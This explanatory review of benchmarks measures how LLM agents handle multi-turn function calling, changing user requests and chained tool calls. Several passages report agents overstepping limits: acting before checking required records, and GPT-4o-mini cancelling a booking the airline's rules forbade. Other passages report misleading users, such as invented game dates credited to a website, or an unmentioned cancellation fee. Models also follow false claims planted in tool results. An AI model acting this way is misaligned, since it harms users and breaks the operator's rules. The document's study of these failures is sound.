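The three zeros on programming reflect the limit on tool calls more than how well the models followed the user. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Verified, and the harness allowed 100 calls per turn. GPT 5.1 used them all before it finished, mostly to look through files. Tack and colleagues doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 because these models reached it more easily, and DeepSeek then lost nothing.

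### Which changes do the most damage

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. These are the percentages for GPT 5.5, with two changes of one kind in each of the middle rows:

| Conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Values revealed | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Values revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
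| Function switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Function switches lowered scores the most in mathematics and database queries. Tack and colleagues call them consistently the hardest change, but search is an exception. In search, GPT 5.5 lost 19 points when the user revealed values gradually and only 3 when the user switched functions. It also scored higher with all six changes than with gradual reveals alone, which is hard to explain except by chance or some quirk of the 100 questions.

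Revised values lowered scores surprisingly little. In mathematics, GPT 5.5 lost two points and GPT 5.1 lost one and a half. A current model will therefore usually handle the change correctly when a user moves a trip from 14 to 15 March and nothing else changes. But the simulated user announced corrections explicitly, with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that". Real users may mention a new date without saying that it replaces an old one.

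When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time with two revisions but 82% with two function switches. This suggests that many wrong answers begin with the model misunderstanding the task. Reasoning didn't help on mathematics with all six changes, where GPT 5.1 scored 83% without it and 82% with it.

Models may also treat old details as relevant after the user changes topic. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models at each turn whether the topic had changed and which earlier messages still mattered. No earlier messages mattered at a real change of topic, but in question-and-answer conversations Llama 3.1 8B still listed some at 88% of changes, sometimes after correctly recognizing the change. GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so at fewer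 than 1%. Casual chats were harder, and o3 listed earlier messages at 31% of topic changes in them. Most models were also worse at noticing changes that came later in the conversation. The study measured only which messages the models listed as relevant, so it is unclear how often an old detail would have ended up in a tool call.

Two kinds of reminder recovered part of the lost performance in the evolving-intent study. One was a fixed instruction to list every condition from the conversation before answering. The other was a full statement of the user's current request, with outdated values removed. On database queries with function switches, GPT 5.5 scored 75% with the full statement, up from 65% without it but still below its 80% on the original questions. An ordinary harness could not reliably add such a statement, because writing it requires first working out what the user wants.

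Training on this kind of conversation also helped. After fewer than 50 training steps, the small model Qwen3-4B improved from 64% to 76% on mathematics with changing requests, and its score on the original problems didn't fall.

These results may not fully apply to function calling. The school mathematics and database query tasks didn't require calls to functions like an airline's or a bank's. In the search and programming tasks, the models called functions to find documents or edit files, but they didn't usually have to copy the user's details into the calls as arguments. The scoring also ignores everything before the last turn, so a travel assistant could be scored as correct for its final answer even if it had already spent the user's money on the 14 March flight before the user corrected the date.

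### Why models lose track

Length is an obvious suspect, but it explains little here. Most of the conversations in the shard experiment fit within 8,000 tokens, far less than these models can handle. Tack and colleagues tested the number of turns directly with GPT 5.1 on mathematics:

| Conversation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Four turns, three changes | 87.0% |
| Seven turns, the same three changes and three repeated messages | 87.5% |
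| Seven turns, six changes | 82.0% |

Three extra turns did no harm when they contained nothing new.

Forgetting doesn't explain much either. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini Mem0, a memory tool that stores facts from the conversation and returns those that seem relevant. The model's average score over four kinds of task rose only from 54% to 57%, compared with 87% when it had the whole request.

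Laban and colleagues blame the models' own early answers. A model that answers before it has all the details must fill the gaps with assumptions. Those assumptions stay in the context, and the model builds its next answer on them even when they are wrong. This problem is called context pollution.

In one of their conversations, for example, a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what the pastries were. The model made up four kinds, including a chocolate croissant. When the user then said that Andrew had made 200 mini cinnamon rolls, the model added them as a fifth kind instead of discarding the other four. It kept the invented pastries for several turns, and its final answer covered only some of the real ones.

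The overall figures show the same pattern. On programming and mathematics, models scored 31% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when they waited until the last fifth. Answers also got longer as conversations went on. Even correct programs were 27% longer after a conversation than after a single request, possibly because they still contained code from earlier attempts.

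This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Laban and colleagues didn't control when a model answered, so models may have answered early on problems that were harder for other reasons. The comparison also leaves out function calling, where models nearly always attempted an answer in the first turn. Longer replies had lower scores on the other five tasks, which Laban and colleagues attribute to the extra assumptions in those replies, but in function calling the shortest replies scored lowest.

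Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume. They split the chance of a good response R to a conversation C into two parts, summed over everything the user might want (I):

```
P(R | C) = sum over I of  P(R | I) × P(I | C)
```

P(R | I) is the model's ability to do a task it has understood, and P(I | C) is its ability to work out what the task is. If a model makes the right calls 95% of the time when it understands the request, but understands it only half the time and otherwise fails, it will succeed in about 48% of conversations. In this account, the model can still do the task, but it guesses what an average user would want. If the actual user then adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model treats the lack of objection as approval. The simulated user rarely objected to such guesses.

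To test this, Liu and colleagues placed a second model, which they call a mediator, between the user and the assistant. It rewrote the conversation as one complete request, following rules it had drawn from a few earlier failures. On the function-calling task, this recovered most of the loss:

| Model | Whole request | One shard per turn | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.7% | 45.5% | 85.7% |
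| GPT-5.2 | 90.2% | 35.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 92.2% | 42.3% | 88.0% |

The improvement is large, but reduced context pollution could also explain it. The assistant received only the rewritten request, so it never saw its own earlier answers. One of the mediator's rules was to use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. So the experiment can't separate the effect of a clearer request from that of a cleaner context.

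Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models or better training can't solve the problem alone, because the user has left out necessary information. That can be true in the middle of a conversation, but by the end of these conversations the user had revealed everything, and models did nearly as well as usual when the same shards came in a single message. Models also kept between 25% and 75% of their original scores on the function-calling task, which suggests that differences in how developers build and train them matter.

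Another test from the shard experiment helps to separate the two explanations. After the last shard, the user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every detail again. The model no longer had to guess what the user wanted or whether its assumptions were acceptable, but its earlier answers were still in the context. These are the average scores on four kinds of task, including function calling:

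| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All shards in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One shard per turn, then a full restatement | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| One shard per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |

The restatement recovered about half of the loss for each model. Misunderstanding what the user wanted could explain that half, but it can't easily explain the rest, because the last message was now as complete as the single-message version. The main remaining difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's wrong answers. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, at least for these two models from 2024. The split is rough, and the share due to pollution may be larger, since the restatement also gave the models an extra attempt.

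The explanations call for different remedies. If the model has misinterpreted the request, a clarifying question or a restatement should help. If its earlier answers are causing the errors, the harness may have to remove them or start a new context. Telling a model to expect missing details isn't enough. When Laban and colleagues added an instruction that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification, GPT-4o's average score rose by only one point, and its function-calling score fell from 65% to 59%.

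### Details from several speakers

In a group chat, the values for one function call may come from different people. For example, one friend proposes mid-November, another suggests the 15th, a third names San Francisco, and then someone asks the assistant to find a rental car. The model has to recognize what the group agreed on, because people may mention dates and cities that they later reject.

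Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DICE-BENCH*, generated 1,607 such conversations with two to four speakers. Each has between one and four rounds, and a round is a discussion that ends in one call. Later rounds depend on earlier ones. An answer counted as correct only if the function and every value matched exactly. The table compares GPT-4o, which had the highest average of the 19 models they tested, with people who did a sample of the same tasks:

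| Rounds | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 80% |
| 2 | 61% | 69% |
| 3 | 62% | 52% |
| 4 | 59% | 49% |

Adding speakers made no clear difference. GPT-4o scored 61% with two speakers and 62% with three or four. Scores fell more in the second round, when the model had to take into account an earlier discussion and its result.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding details scattered over many messages, rather than the conversation's length. Their measure of scatter can't establish this because it also rises with length. Quadrupling the number of messages while keeping the same details would double the measured scatter.

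The human results are another reason for caution, since people got only about half of the four-round tasks right, and GPT-4o did better than they did from the third round on. Either keeping track of such conversations is hard for anyone, or some of the expected answers are debatable. Several of the smaller models also scored very low because they didn't write their calls in the required format, so they failed even when they had found the right values.

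### False statements in the context

A model that follows a conversation closely will also take in false statements. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) added one misleading sentence to each of 197 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. In some runs, the user made a plausible but false claim about which operation would do the job. In others, a tool result contained a note that conflicted with what the user wanted, as could happen with an outdated tool.

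They tested 11 models, most of them specially trained for function calling, and counted how often each one called the function that the sentence suggested:

| Source of the false statement | Average share of tasks in which the model followed it |
|---|---|
| User, stated confidently | 36% |
| User, stated with some doubt | 28% |
| Tool result | 28% |

A model might have made some of these calls anyway, so the change in task success is better evidence of harm. The models completed 63% of tasks on average when there was no false statement. In each model's worst condition, success fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and larger ones were not reliably more resistant to false statements.

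Some of the damage doesn't show up in the success rate. Waqas and colleagues found that models made the call suggested by the misleading tool note in about 15% of cases where the task succeeded both with and without the note. The benchmark checks the state of the simulated service at the end, so it can miss a call that only looks something up or that the model later reverses. In a real service, such a call might expose private data or charge a fee.

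A general instruction to trust the latest message would help with revised dates but make this worse. Whether a model should accept a new statement depends on its subject. Users decide when they want to travel, so a new date should replace the old one. But they can be wrong about what cancel_booking does, so the model should rely on the function's schema for that.

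## How often do agents finish tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones?

A traveler who asks for a booking needs every step to go right, because three correct calls out of four don't buy a ticket. The probability that an agent gets through n steps without an error is a product:

```
P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × ... × P(step n | steps 1 to n−1)
```

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds, given that all the earlier ones did. If every factor has the same value p, the product is p^n, as in Pai and Xian's MD5 test:

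| Success per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

Real agents' results differ from those in this table. Errors tend to cluster, because a hard task is often hard at several steps and one wrong value can make every call that uses it wrong. For the same average accuracy per step, clustering leaves more tasks free of errors. An agent can also notice and fix a mistake. But later steps may be harder because the context has grown.

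### Chains of calls

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tested chains of calls in a way that kept early errors from affecting later calls. People wrote 109 conversations, playing both the user and the agent, with 86 functions for work such as travel booking and human resources. They included complications such as missing values and changes of goal. The agent had to call functions at 313 points, and at 93 of them it needed two or more calls before it could reply. For example, it has to look up an employee's ID before it can find out how many days of leave the employee has left.

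Alkhouli and colleagues gave each model the correct earlier calls and their results before every call in a chain, regardless of what the model had written itself. They then multiplied the scores of the individual calls to get a score for the whole chain. On chains of two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21%, Amazon's Nova Pro 17% and Llama 3.1 405B 16%, and the other models stayed below 15%. On longer chains, Nova Pro scored 18%, and no other model had more than a few successes.

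A mediocre score on single calls can become a very poor one on chains, even if the second call is no harder than the first. A model that gets each call right 46% of the time will score 21% on chains of two, which could explain the low results here. The models were weak on this test in general. The best of them, Nova Pro, averaged 41% over all the function-calling points, including those that needed only one call. The test is weak evidence about current agents because it had fewer than 50 chains of each kind and used models from 2024.

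### Acting too early

Newer agents usually pass returned values to later calls correctly. They fail more often by acting before they have checked what they need to know. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this failure with SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases from six areas, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In each case, the agent receives an instruction, functions that read records, and functions that make changes, such as issuing a refund.

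To pass a case with a single action, the agent must read every required record and then make exactly one correct call. The records must concern the right item, so reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 does not establish the amount of charge C2, even if the two are equal. In a linear workflow, the agent must take two or more actions in sequence, and later calls must contain values that earlier ones returned. In a branching workflow, some actions are independent, so their order can vary. A program, not a language model, checks the log of each run.

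Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses, and ran every case three times. These are the success rates in the harness that belongs to each model's family:

| Model and harness | Judging a proposed action | Single action | Linear workflow | Branching workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5% | 52.7% | 58.3% | 64.4% |
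| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 61.1% | 65.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7% | 32.1% | 12.1% | 34.1% |

The highest and lowest of the ten pairs' scores for that kind of task, 65.2% and 12.1%, were both on linear workflows. In the first column, the agents only had to say whether a proposed action was allowed, and nearly all of them could.

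For four of the five models in the table, workflows with several actions were not much harder than cases with one, which suggests that actions were not the weak point for those models. Most of the steps in these tasks are reads, and the number of reads hardly varies. A single-action case requires 6.5 reads on average, a linear workflow 7.1 and a branching one 5.9, although the branching workflows contain almost four actions each.

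In single-action runs where the agent acted, it did so before finishing the required reading 37.0% to 66.9% of the time, depending on the pair of model and harness. When agents finished the reading first, they succeeded in 93.2% to 100% of runs for nine of the ten pairs. The tenth pair, DeepSeek in a general-purpose harness called Inspect, succeeded in 83.3%.

The runs in which agents finished reading may have been the easier ones, so an agent forced to read everything might not succeed nearly every time. The test also fails some correct calls, since an agent can guess the right refund without checking that the charge was a duplicate. This is less serious if the required reading was really necessary. Lin and colleagues had pairs of annotators review a sample of 120 cases, and they agreed 93% of the time on whether a requirement was necessary. So the requirements are mostly reasonable, but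 a few are open to dispute.

DeepSeek and GLM could often recognize a correct action that they failed to carry out. Lin and colleagues gave each model all the evidence for 100 single-action cases, along with a valid action to assess. The models approved the action in 95% to 99% of cases, and in a separate check they rejected all 24 invalid actions. When they had to collect the evidence and write the call themselves, they succeeded on only 28% to 52% of the same cases.

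Changing the harness sometimes replaced one failure with another. In ZCode, GLM acted too early in 66% of the single-action cases. In Inspect, it acted too early in 29% and never acted in another 37%, so its overall failure rate stayed at about 69%.

### Right value read, wrong value sent

A model can pass a wrong argument even after reading all the information it needs. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to submit the bibliography for a research review. It read a record that listed the bibliography's identifier as cites_filtered_v3 and the review's as rev_cutoff_61. It then submitted the correct identifier for the review but cset_filtered_61 for the bibliography, and the simulator rejected the call. The wrong identifier ends in the same number as the review's, so the model may have blended the two, though one example can't establish that. Checking where each value came from could catch this kind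 of error.

In another case, the same model had to change a setting on a service called admin-api and then create a task to validate the change. It correctly passed the identifier returned by the first action, but filled a field called reference_id with the change request number, CHG-DIAG-013, instead of the service name. The field's vague name makes that mistake easy, and a better description in the schema might have prevented it.

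DeepSeek completed a harder chain without an error, sending a medical specimen to a laboratory in five actions: register custody, print a label, dispatch a courier, record the arrival and create a follow-up task. Each action after the first needed an identifier that the previous one had returned, and DeepSeek copied all four correctly. Claude Opus 5 also passed every returned identifier correctly while filing a compliance report, but the simulator rejected the last of its four actions because the agent hadn't read a required legal rule. Lin and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each failure is.

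### When a decisive record is missing

If agents act early because they haven't looked, they should stop once they look and find nothing. Lin and colleagues tested this on 43 single-action cases by making one decisive record unavailable. They used DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen in their own harnesses, and varied what else the agent received:

| Condition | DeepSeek acted | GLM acted | Qwen acted |
|---|---|---|---|
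| Record unavailable | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| Same, with a warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| Same, with the relevant function results placed in front of the agent | 42% | 33% | 30% |
| Same, with a claim by the requester that the record was satisfactory | 14% | 23% | 14% |

Agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often when the record was removed, but they still acted about half the time. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted without the record, they had called the function that should have returned it. They also called that function more often than when the record was available, which suggests that they were responding to its absence, although the count can't show that an agent noticed the record was missing before acting.

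The warning, a general instruction to be careful that didn't mention a specific record, had no clear effect. Oddly, the requester's claim made agents much more careful, perhaps because it drew attention to one record and conflicted with what the function returned.

This test didn't include Claude or GPT. In the reservation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI reliably refrained from acting when a search result showed a second match. A missing record is a weaker signal than a result that shows a problem, so those models might still do worse on this test.

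### Three requests in one conversation

SafeActBench gives an agent its whole instruction at the start. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested conversations in which a user makes a vague request, then asks two more questions that build on the answers. In one, the user has heard that "there's a big game coming up soon" and wants to know when it is. The user means a Los Angeles Lakers game in October, but says so only if the agent asks.

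The benchmark has 2,620 such problems and more than 11,000 functions, about 26 of which are available to the agent in a typical conversation. Qwen3-32B plays the user. Each function call returns a stored earlier response or, if there isn't one, a response made up by a language model. Another model, gpt-oss, judges whether each answer fully met the user's need. On a sample, its verdicts agreed substantially with people's.

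Nine models took the test. The last column gives the share of conversations in which all three requests succeeded:

| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All requests | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 67.5% | 36.4% |
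| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 63.9% | 62.0% | 64.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 61.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.6% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 60.9% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 57.0% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | 55.2% | 24.9% |

The best model handled 69.6% of requests but only 39.8% of whole conversations. If success on the three requests in a conversation were independent, the second figure would be 0.696³, or about 34%. The actual figure is higher, so successes tend to fall in the same conversations. Differences in difficulty between conversations could alone explain the gap. For example, a model that succeeds on 90% of requests in half of the conversations and 50% in the other half averages 70%, but completes (0.9³ + 0.5³) / 2, or about 43%, of the conversations.

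Errors can also spread from one request to the next. In the Lakers conversation, GPT-OSS asked the right question but found no schedule, so it invented three dates and attributed them to the league's website. The simulated user can't see function results and took the dates as fact. It then asked about the start time of one of the invented games, and after that about the food there.

Every model did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request, by about eight or nine percentage points on average. Some of this drop may come from the scoring rather than from models losing track of earlier details. Gholami and colleagues warn that the judge is given only the function results from the current request. If an agent correctly reuses a figure from an earlier request, the judge may treat the figure as having no source.

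The judge marked figures in one of Gemma 4's answers as fabricated, although they came from an earlier function result. That function had reported that a user's wallet held 2.5 units of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and 3,000 of another, USDC. When the user asked for a breakdown, a different function returned an empty list, and Gemma repeated the earlier figures. Gemma should probably have mentioned that the two results conflicted, so the answer may still deserve to fail, but not for fabrication.

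The judge's explanations allow a rough estimate of the size of this problem. A keyword search by Gholami and colleagues found complaints about unsupported content in 7.3% of failed first requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. Given the average failure rates, that is about 2% of all first requests and 7% of all follow-ups. If the judge was wrong in all of these cases, about half of the average decline would disappear. But many of the complaints must be right, since models do invent things.

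The timing of the decline also fits poorly with gradual forgetting. Most of the loss comes at the first follow-up, and scores then stay roughly level, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-27B recovering about three points. Follow-ups are also a different kind of request from the vague opening question, which may explain some of the drop. GPT-OSS declined most, but in 56% of its conversations it wrote at least one answer as ordinary text instead of through the required function. The harness treated that text as a message to the user and left the request open.

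### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can succeed at the same task repeatedly, which an average over many tasks doesn't show. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent helps that customer by calling functions while following the company's rules. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. The agent can word its replies however it likes and take different steps, as long as the final orders or bookings are correct.

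Yao and colleagues then ran each task several times and calculated pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If it made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) = the number of ways to choose b items from a
```

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent books the right flight in six of eight attempts. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate for four attempts is therefore 15/70, or 21%, although the estimate for a single attempt is 75%.

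A similar measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, gives the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same six successes in eight attempts, the two move in opposite directions:

| Attempts (k) | All succeed (pass^k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 54% | 96% |
| 4 | 21% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

Pass@k is a sensible measure for a program that can be tested before use, because a developer can discard the failed attempts. A customer who has paid for the wrong flight can't discard the attempt, so pass^k fits bookings better.

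The formula with C(c, k) is correct on average over many tasks, though it can be too low or too high for any one of them. Raising the observed 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method gives results that are too high on average because 75% is a noisy estimate from only eight attempts.

Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate, as does the unreliability measure of Laban and colleagues. If an agent always succeeds at three quarters of the tasks and always fails at the rest, its pass^4 is 75%, but if it has a 75% chance of success in each attempt at every task, its pass^4 is 32%. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

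*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added customers who have their own functions. In the new tasks, set at a telephone company's support desk, the agent can't fix everything itself and has to guide the customer, for example to change a setting on their phone. The agents did significantly worse than when they controlled all the functions, so some failures came from communicating with the customer rather than from working out the solution. Both parties also change the situation as they go, so something the agent read earlier may no longer be true.

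### Scores in late 2026

The leading models now complete most of the original tasks. Sierra, which develops τ-bench, put the best text models of spring 2026 at about 85% for a single attempt, compared with 54% for GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers. Voice agents reached 67% in April, up from 30% eight months earlier.

The airline tasks are the hardest of the older ones. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results, from a company that passes developers' requests on to many models, had these at or near the top on 3 December 2026:

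| Model | Airline tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.7% |

The differences are too small to rank these models, since one model's score can vary by one to three points between runs. GPT-5.1 is a year old but does as well as much newer models. The remaining tasks may be unusually hard, and some of the reference answers may be wrong. Sierra corrected older tasks when it released the next version, τ³-bench, in March 2026.

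An agent that completes 80% of tasks on a single attempt could complete anywhere from 41% to 80% of them four times in a row. The figure would be 41% if every task had the same 80% chance of success, and 80% if the agent always failed the same fifth of the tasks. OpenRouter publishes no pass^k scores that would show where in this range an agent falls, but in one of its examples an agent succeeds and fails at the same task. A customer wanted to cancel a cheap ticket that the airline's rules didn't allow the agent to cancel. GPT-4o-mini correctly refused in one run and canceled the booking in another.

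In another of the company's examples, a single late mistake made the whole task fail. A customer asked the agent to downgrade five business-class reservations and report the total saving. GPT-4o-mini changed all five correctly but added up only some of the fares, so it reported a saving of $14,965 instead of $23,553, and the run scored zero. That score seems fair because the customer asked for the total and got a wrong one, though an airline would not have had to reverse any of the changes.

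The newest text tasks are much harder. In the banking tasks of τ³-bench, the agent starts without the rules and has to find them, along with the functions it needs, in about 700 connected documents. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the best models in the original published tests completed about 25% of the 97 tasks in one attempt. Even with the necessary documents already in the prompt, the best completed only about 40%. Finding the rules is therefore only part of the difficulty, because the agent also has to apply them correctly over a long conversation in which it reads and changes customers' accounts.

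Scores have risen since then. On 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best agents therefore still fail about half of these tasks on a single attempt. Better models probably explain much of the rise from 25%, but the testers may have set up the document search differently.

### Tasks across several domains

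A request to plan a trip can involve a flight, a hotel, a rental car and a restaurant, and details from one booking often determine another. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 11 single services of this kind and 14 combinations of two to 11 services. To pass, an agent must make every call in the reference solution, with every expected argument, and get exactly the same results. Extra calls don't count against it.

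The table shows six of the 12 models. The first two columns of figures give the share of expected calls and arguments that a model produced:

| Model | Expected calls made | Expected arguments correct | At least one of three attempts passed | All three passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96% | 90% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 88% | 51% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 87% | 51% | 34% |
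| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 87% | 55% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 82% | 37% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 74% | 63% | 20% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made 95% of the expected calls and filled in 88% of the expected arguments, yet it passed all three attempts on only about a third of tasks. A conversation contains many arguments, and one wrong value is enough to fail it. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the share of tasks on which an agent would get mixed results over three attempts. This share is 20% for Gemma, so most of its tasks had the same result every time. GPT-OSS was less consistent, at 26%.

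Gemma's lead over larger models calls for some caution because a smaller Gemma model played the user in every conversation, and Gemma agents may follow its phrasing more easily. The exact matching may also reject acceptable solutions. On restaurant tasks, which involve only one service, the models passed an average of only 3.5% of tasks even when one success in three attempts was enough. Winata and colleagues point to the service's 15 functions, more than any other service has, but the low score could also mean that the reference solutions are too narrow.

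Success fell steeply once a task combined four services, and no model passed a single task with eight or 11. That is unsurprising, because an agent that handled each service correctly 60% of the time, independently, would complete only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of the tasks with eight services and 0.4% of those with 11. There were only ten tasks of this size, and Winata and colleagues made them deliberately vague, so the zeros don't show how close an agent came to finishing.

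Conversations often read well even when the agent fails the task. A judge model gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, although the agent often missed at least one required call or value. People's ratings agreed only moderately with the judge's. Still, a customer reading the agent's polite messages would have little reason to suspect that one of the four bookings was wrong.

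## How far can the scores be trusted?

In the travel-planning tasks of T1-BENCH, a judge model rated the conversations as almost perfect, but most of them failed exact matching. The same run can therefore score very high or very low, depending on how a benchmark checks it.

### Four ways to score a run

Suppose a user wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo on 15 March. The agent books fl_204, which leaves on the 14th, notices its mistake, cancels, and books fl_311 for the right day. It then tells the user that the flight on the 15th is booked. The airline charges a cancellation fee, which the agent doesn't mention. The common scoring methods would probably disagree about this run:

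| Method | What it compares | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Structure matching | The agent's calls with reference calls | Fail, because the reference has one booking and no cancellation |
| Running the calls | Their results with the expected results | Pass, because the second booking returned what it should |
| Final-state check | The service's data afterward with the data it should hold | Pass, if the simulator deletes canceled bookings and has no fees |
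| Language-model judge | The conversation with written criteria | Pass, if the judge reads only the last message |

The agent's mistake left the user worse off, so the agent should not pass. Structure matching correctly fails it here, but could also fail an agent whose only fault was searching twice.

Structure matching splits each call into a function name, argument names and values. It doesn't need to run anything, and Patil and colleagues note that it scales easily to thousands of functions. But the reference has to cover every acceptable answer. For example, *BFCL-v3*, a page in the documentation of the benchmarking toolkit EvalScope, shows a question about the area of a triangle where the reference accepts either "units" or an empty string for the optional unit of measure.

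Nobody can foresee every variant. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, examined calls by GPT-5.3-chat that BFCL's matcher had rejected. In one, two search keywords were in a different order. In another, the model had left out a page number whose default was the expected value. A third contained "15 June" where the reference had "15th June". They wrote a more tolerant matcher and applied both to the same calls:

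| Questions | BFCL's matcher | Tolerant matcher |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Hermes | 59.7% | 86.5% |
| Glaive | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| xLAM-60K | 17.4% | 82.3% |
| CONFETTI | 0.0% | 53.2% |

The matcher causes few scoring errors on BFCL's own questions. The large scoring errors arise when researchers reuse it on other data, partly because it crashes when a schema contains the standard type "object". The tolerant matcher may make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong value, because it allows different wording if a small language model rates the phrase as similar to the expected answer.

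Running the calls avoids disputes about wording, but the simulated functions have to work as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked 34 functions that change data in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In a telecom benchmark, the evaluator gives an agent credit for topping up a suspended phone line, which the function should refuse. If a developer repairs the function, the evaluator marks the run as failed.

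A judge model can mark any valid wording as correct, but it may also treat an agent's account of what it did as fact. It can also lack information it needs, as did the judge in ToolTurns that received only the function results from the current request.

### How BFCL checks a conversation

Many of the experiments in earlier sections borrowed questions from BFCL, including the shard experiment and the test with false statements. BFCL uses structure matching for single-turn questions and a form of final-state check for conversations. It has 200 conversations, each in four variants:

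| Variant | What is different |
|---|---|
| Base | The model has the functions and values it needs |
| Missing function | In an added turn, the model lacks a function it needs and should not make a call |
| Missing parameter | In an added turn, the user leaves out a value and supplies it in the next one |
| Long context | The simulated services contain extra material, such as filler files |

The conversations involve eight simulated services with 128 functions: a file system, a trading account, travel booking, vehicle controls, messaging, a social network, a ticket system and a calculator. In one conversation, a user asks the model to add "Omega Industries" to a watchlist, and a function returns the stock code OMEG. Two turns later, the user wants to buy 150 shares of "the stock we just added" at the current price. The model has to reuse the code and look up the price.

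Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, read the code of BFCL's checker. After each turn, it runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if both of these conditions hold:

1. The public data in the two copies are identical.
2. Every result that the reference calls returned in this turn also appears among the results the model has received so far, in any order.

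A turn fails if the reference contains a call and the model made none. A conversation passes only if every turn does.

This check would catch an invented share price, because the order would differ from the reference. It also lets a model take its own route and correct its mistakes, so a pass doesn't mean that the model used the right values the first time. When Agarwal and colleagues ran individual BFCL turns, 12% of GPT-5.4's correct turns and 45% of Qwen-3.5-9B's contained at least one failed call. These could include turns in which the model sent a wrong booking number, received an error and tried again.

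Those shares may be too high because the harness required a call in every request. Seven of the eight models kept making calls until they reached the limit of 21. GPT-5.3-chat repeatedly used echo, a command that writes text, to report its answer.

### Version 4 and current scores

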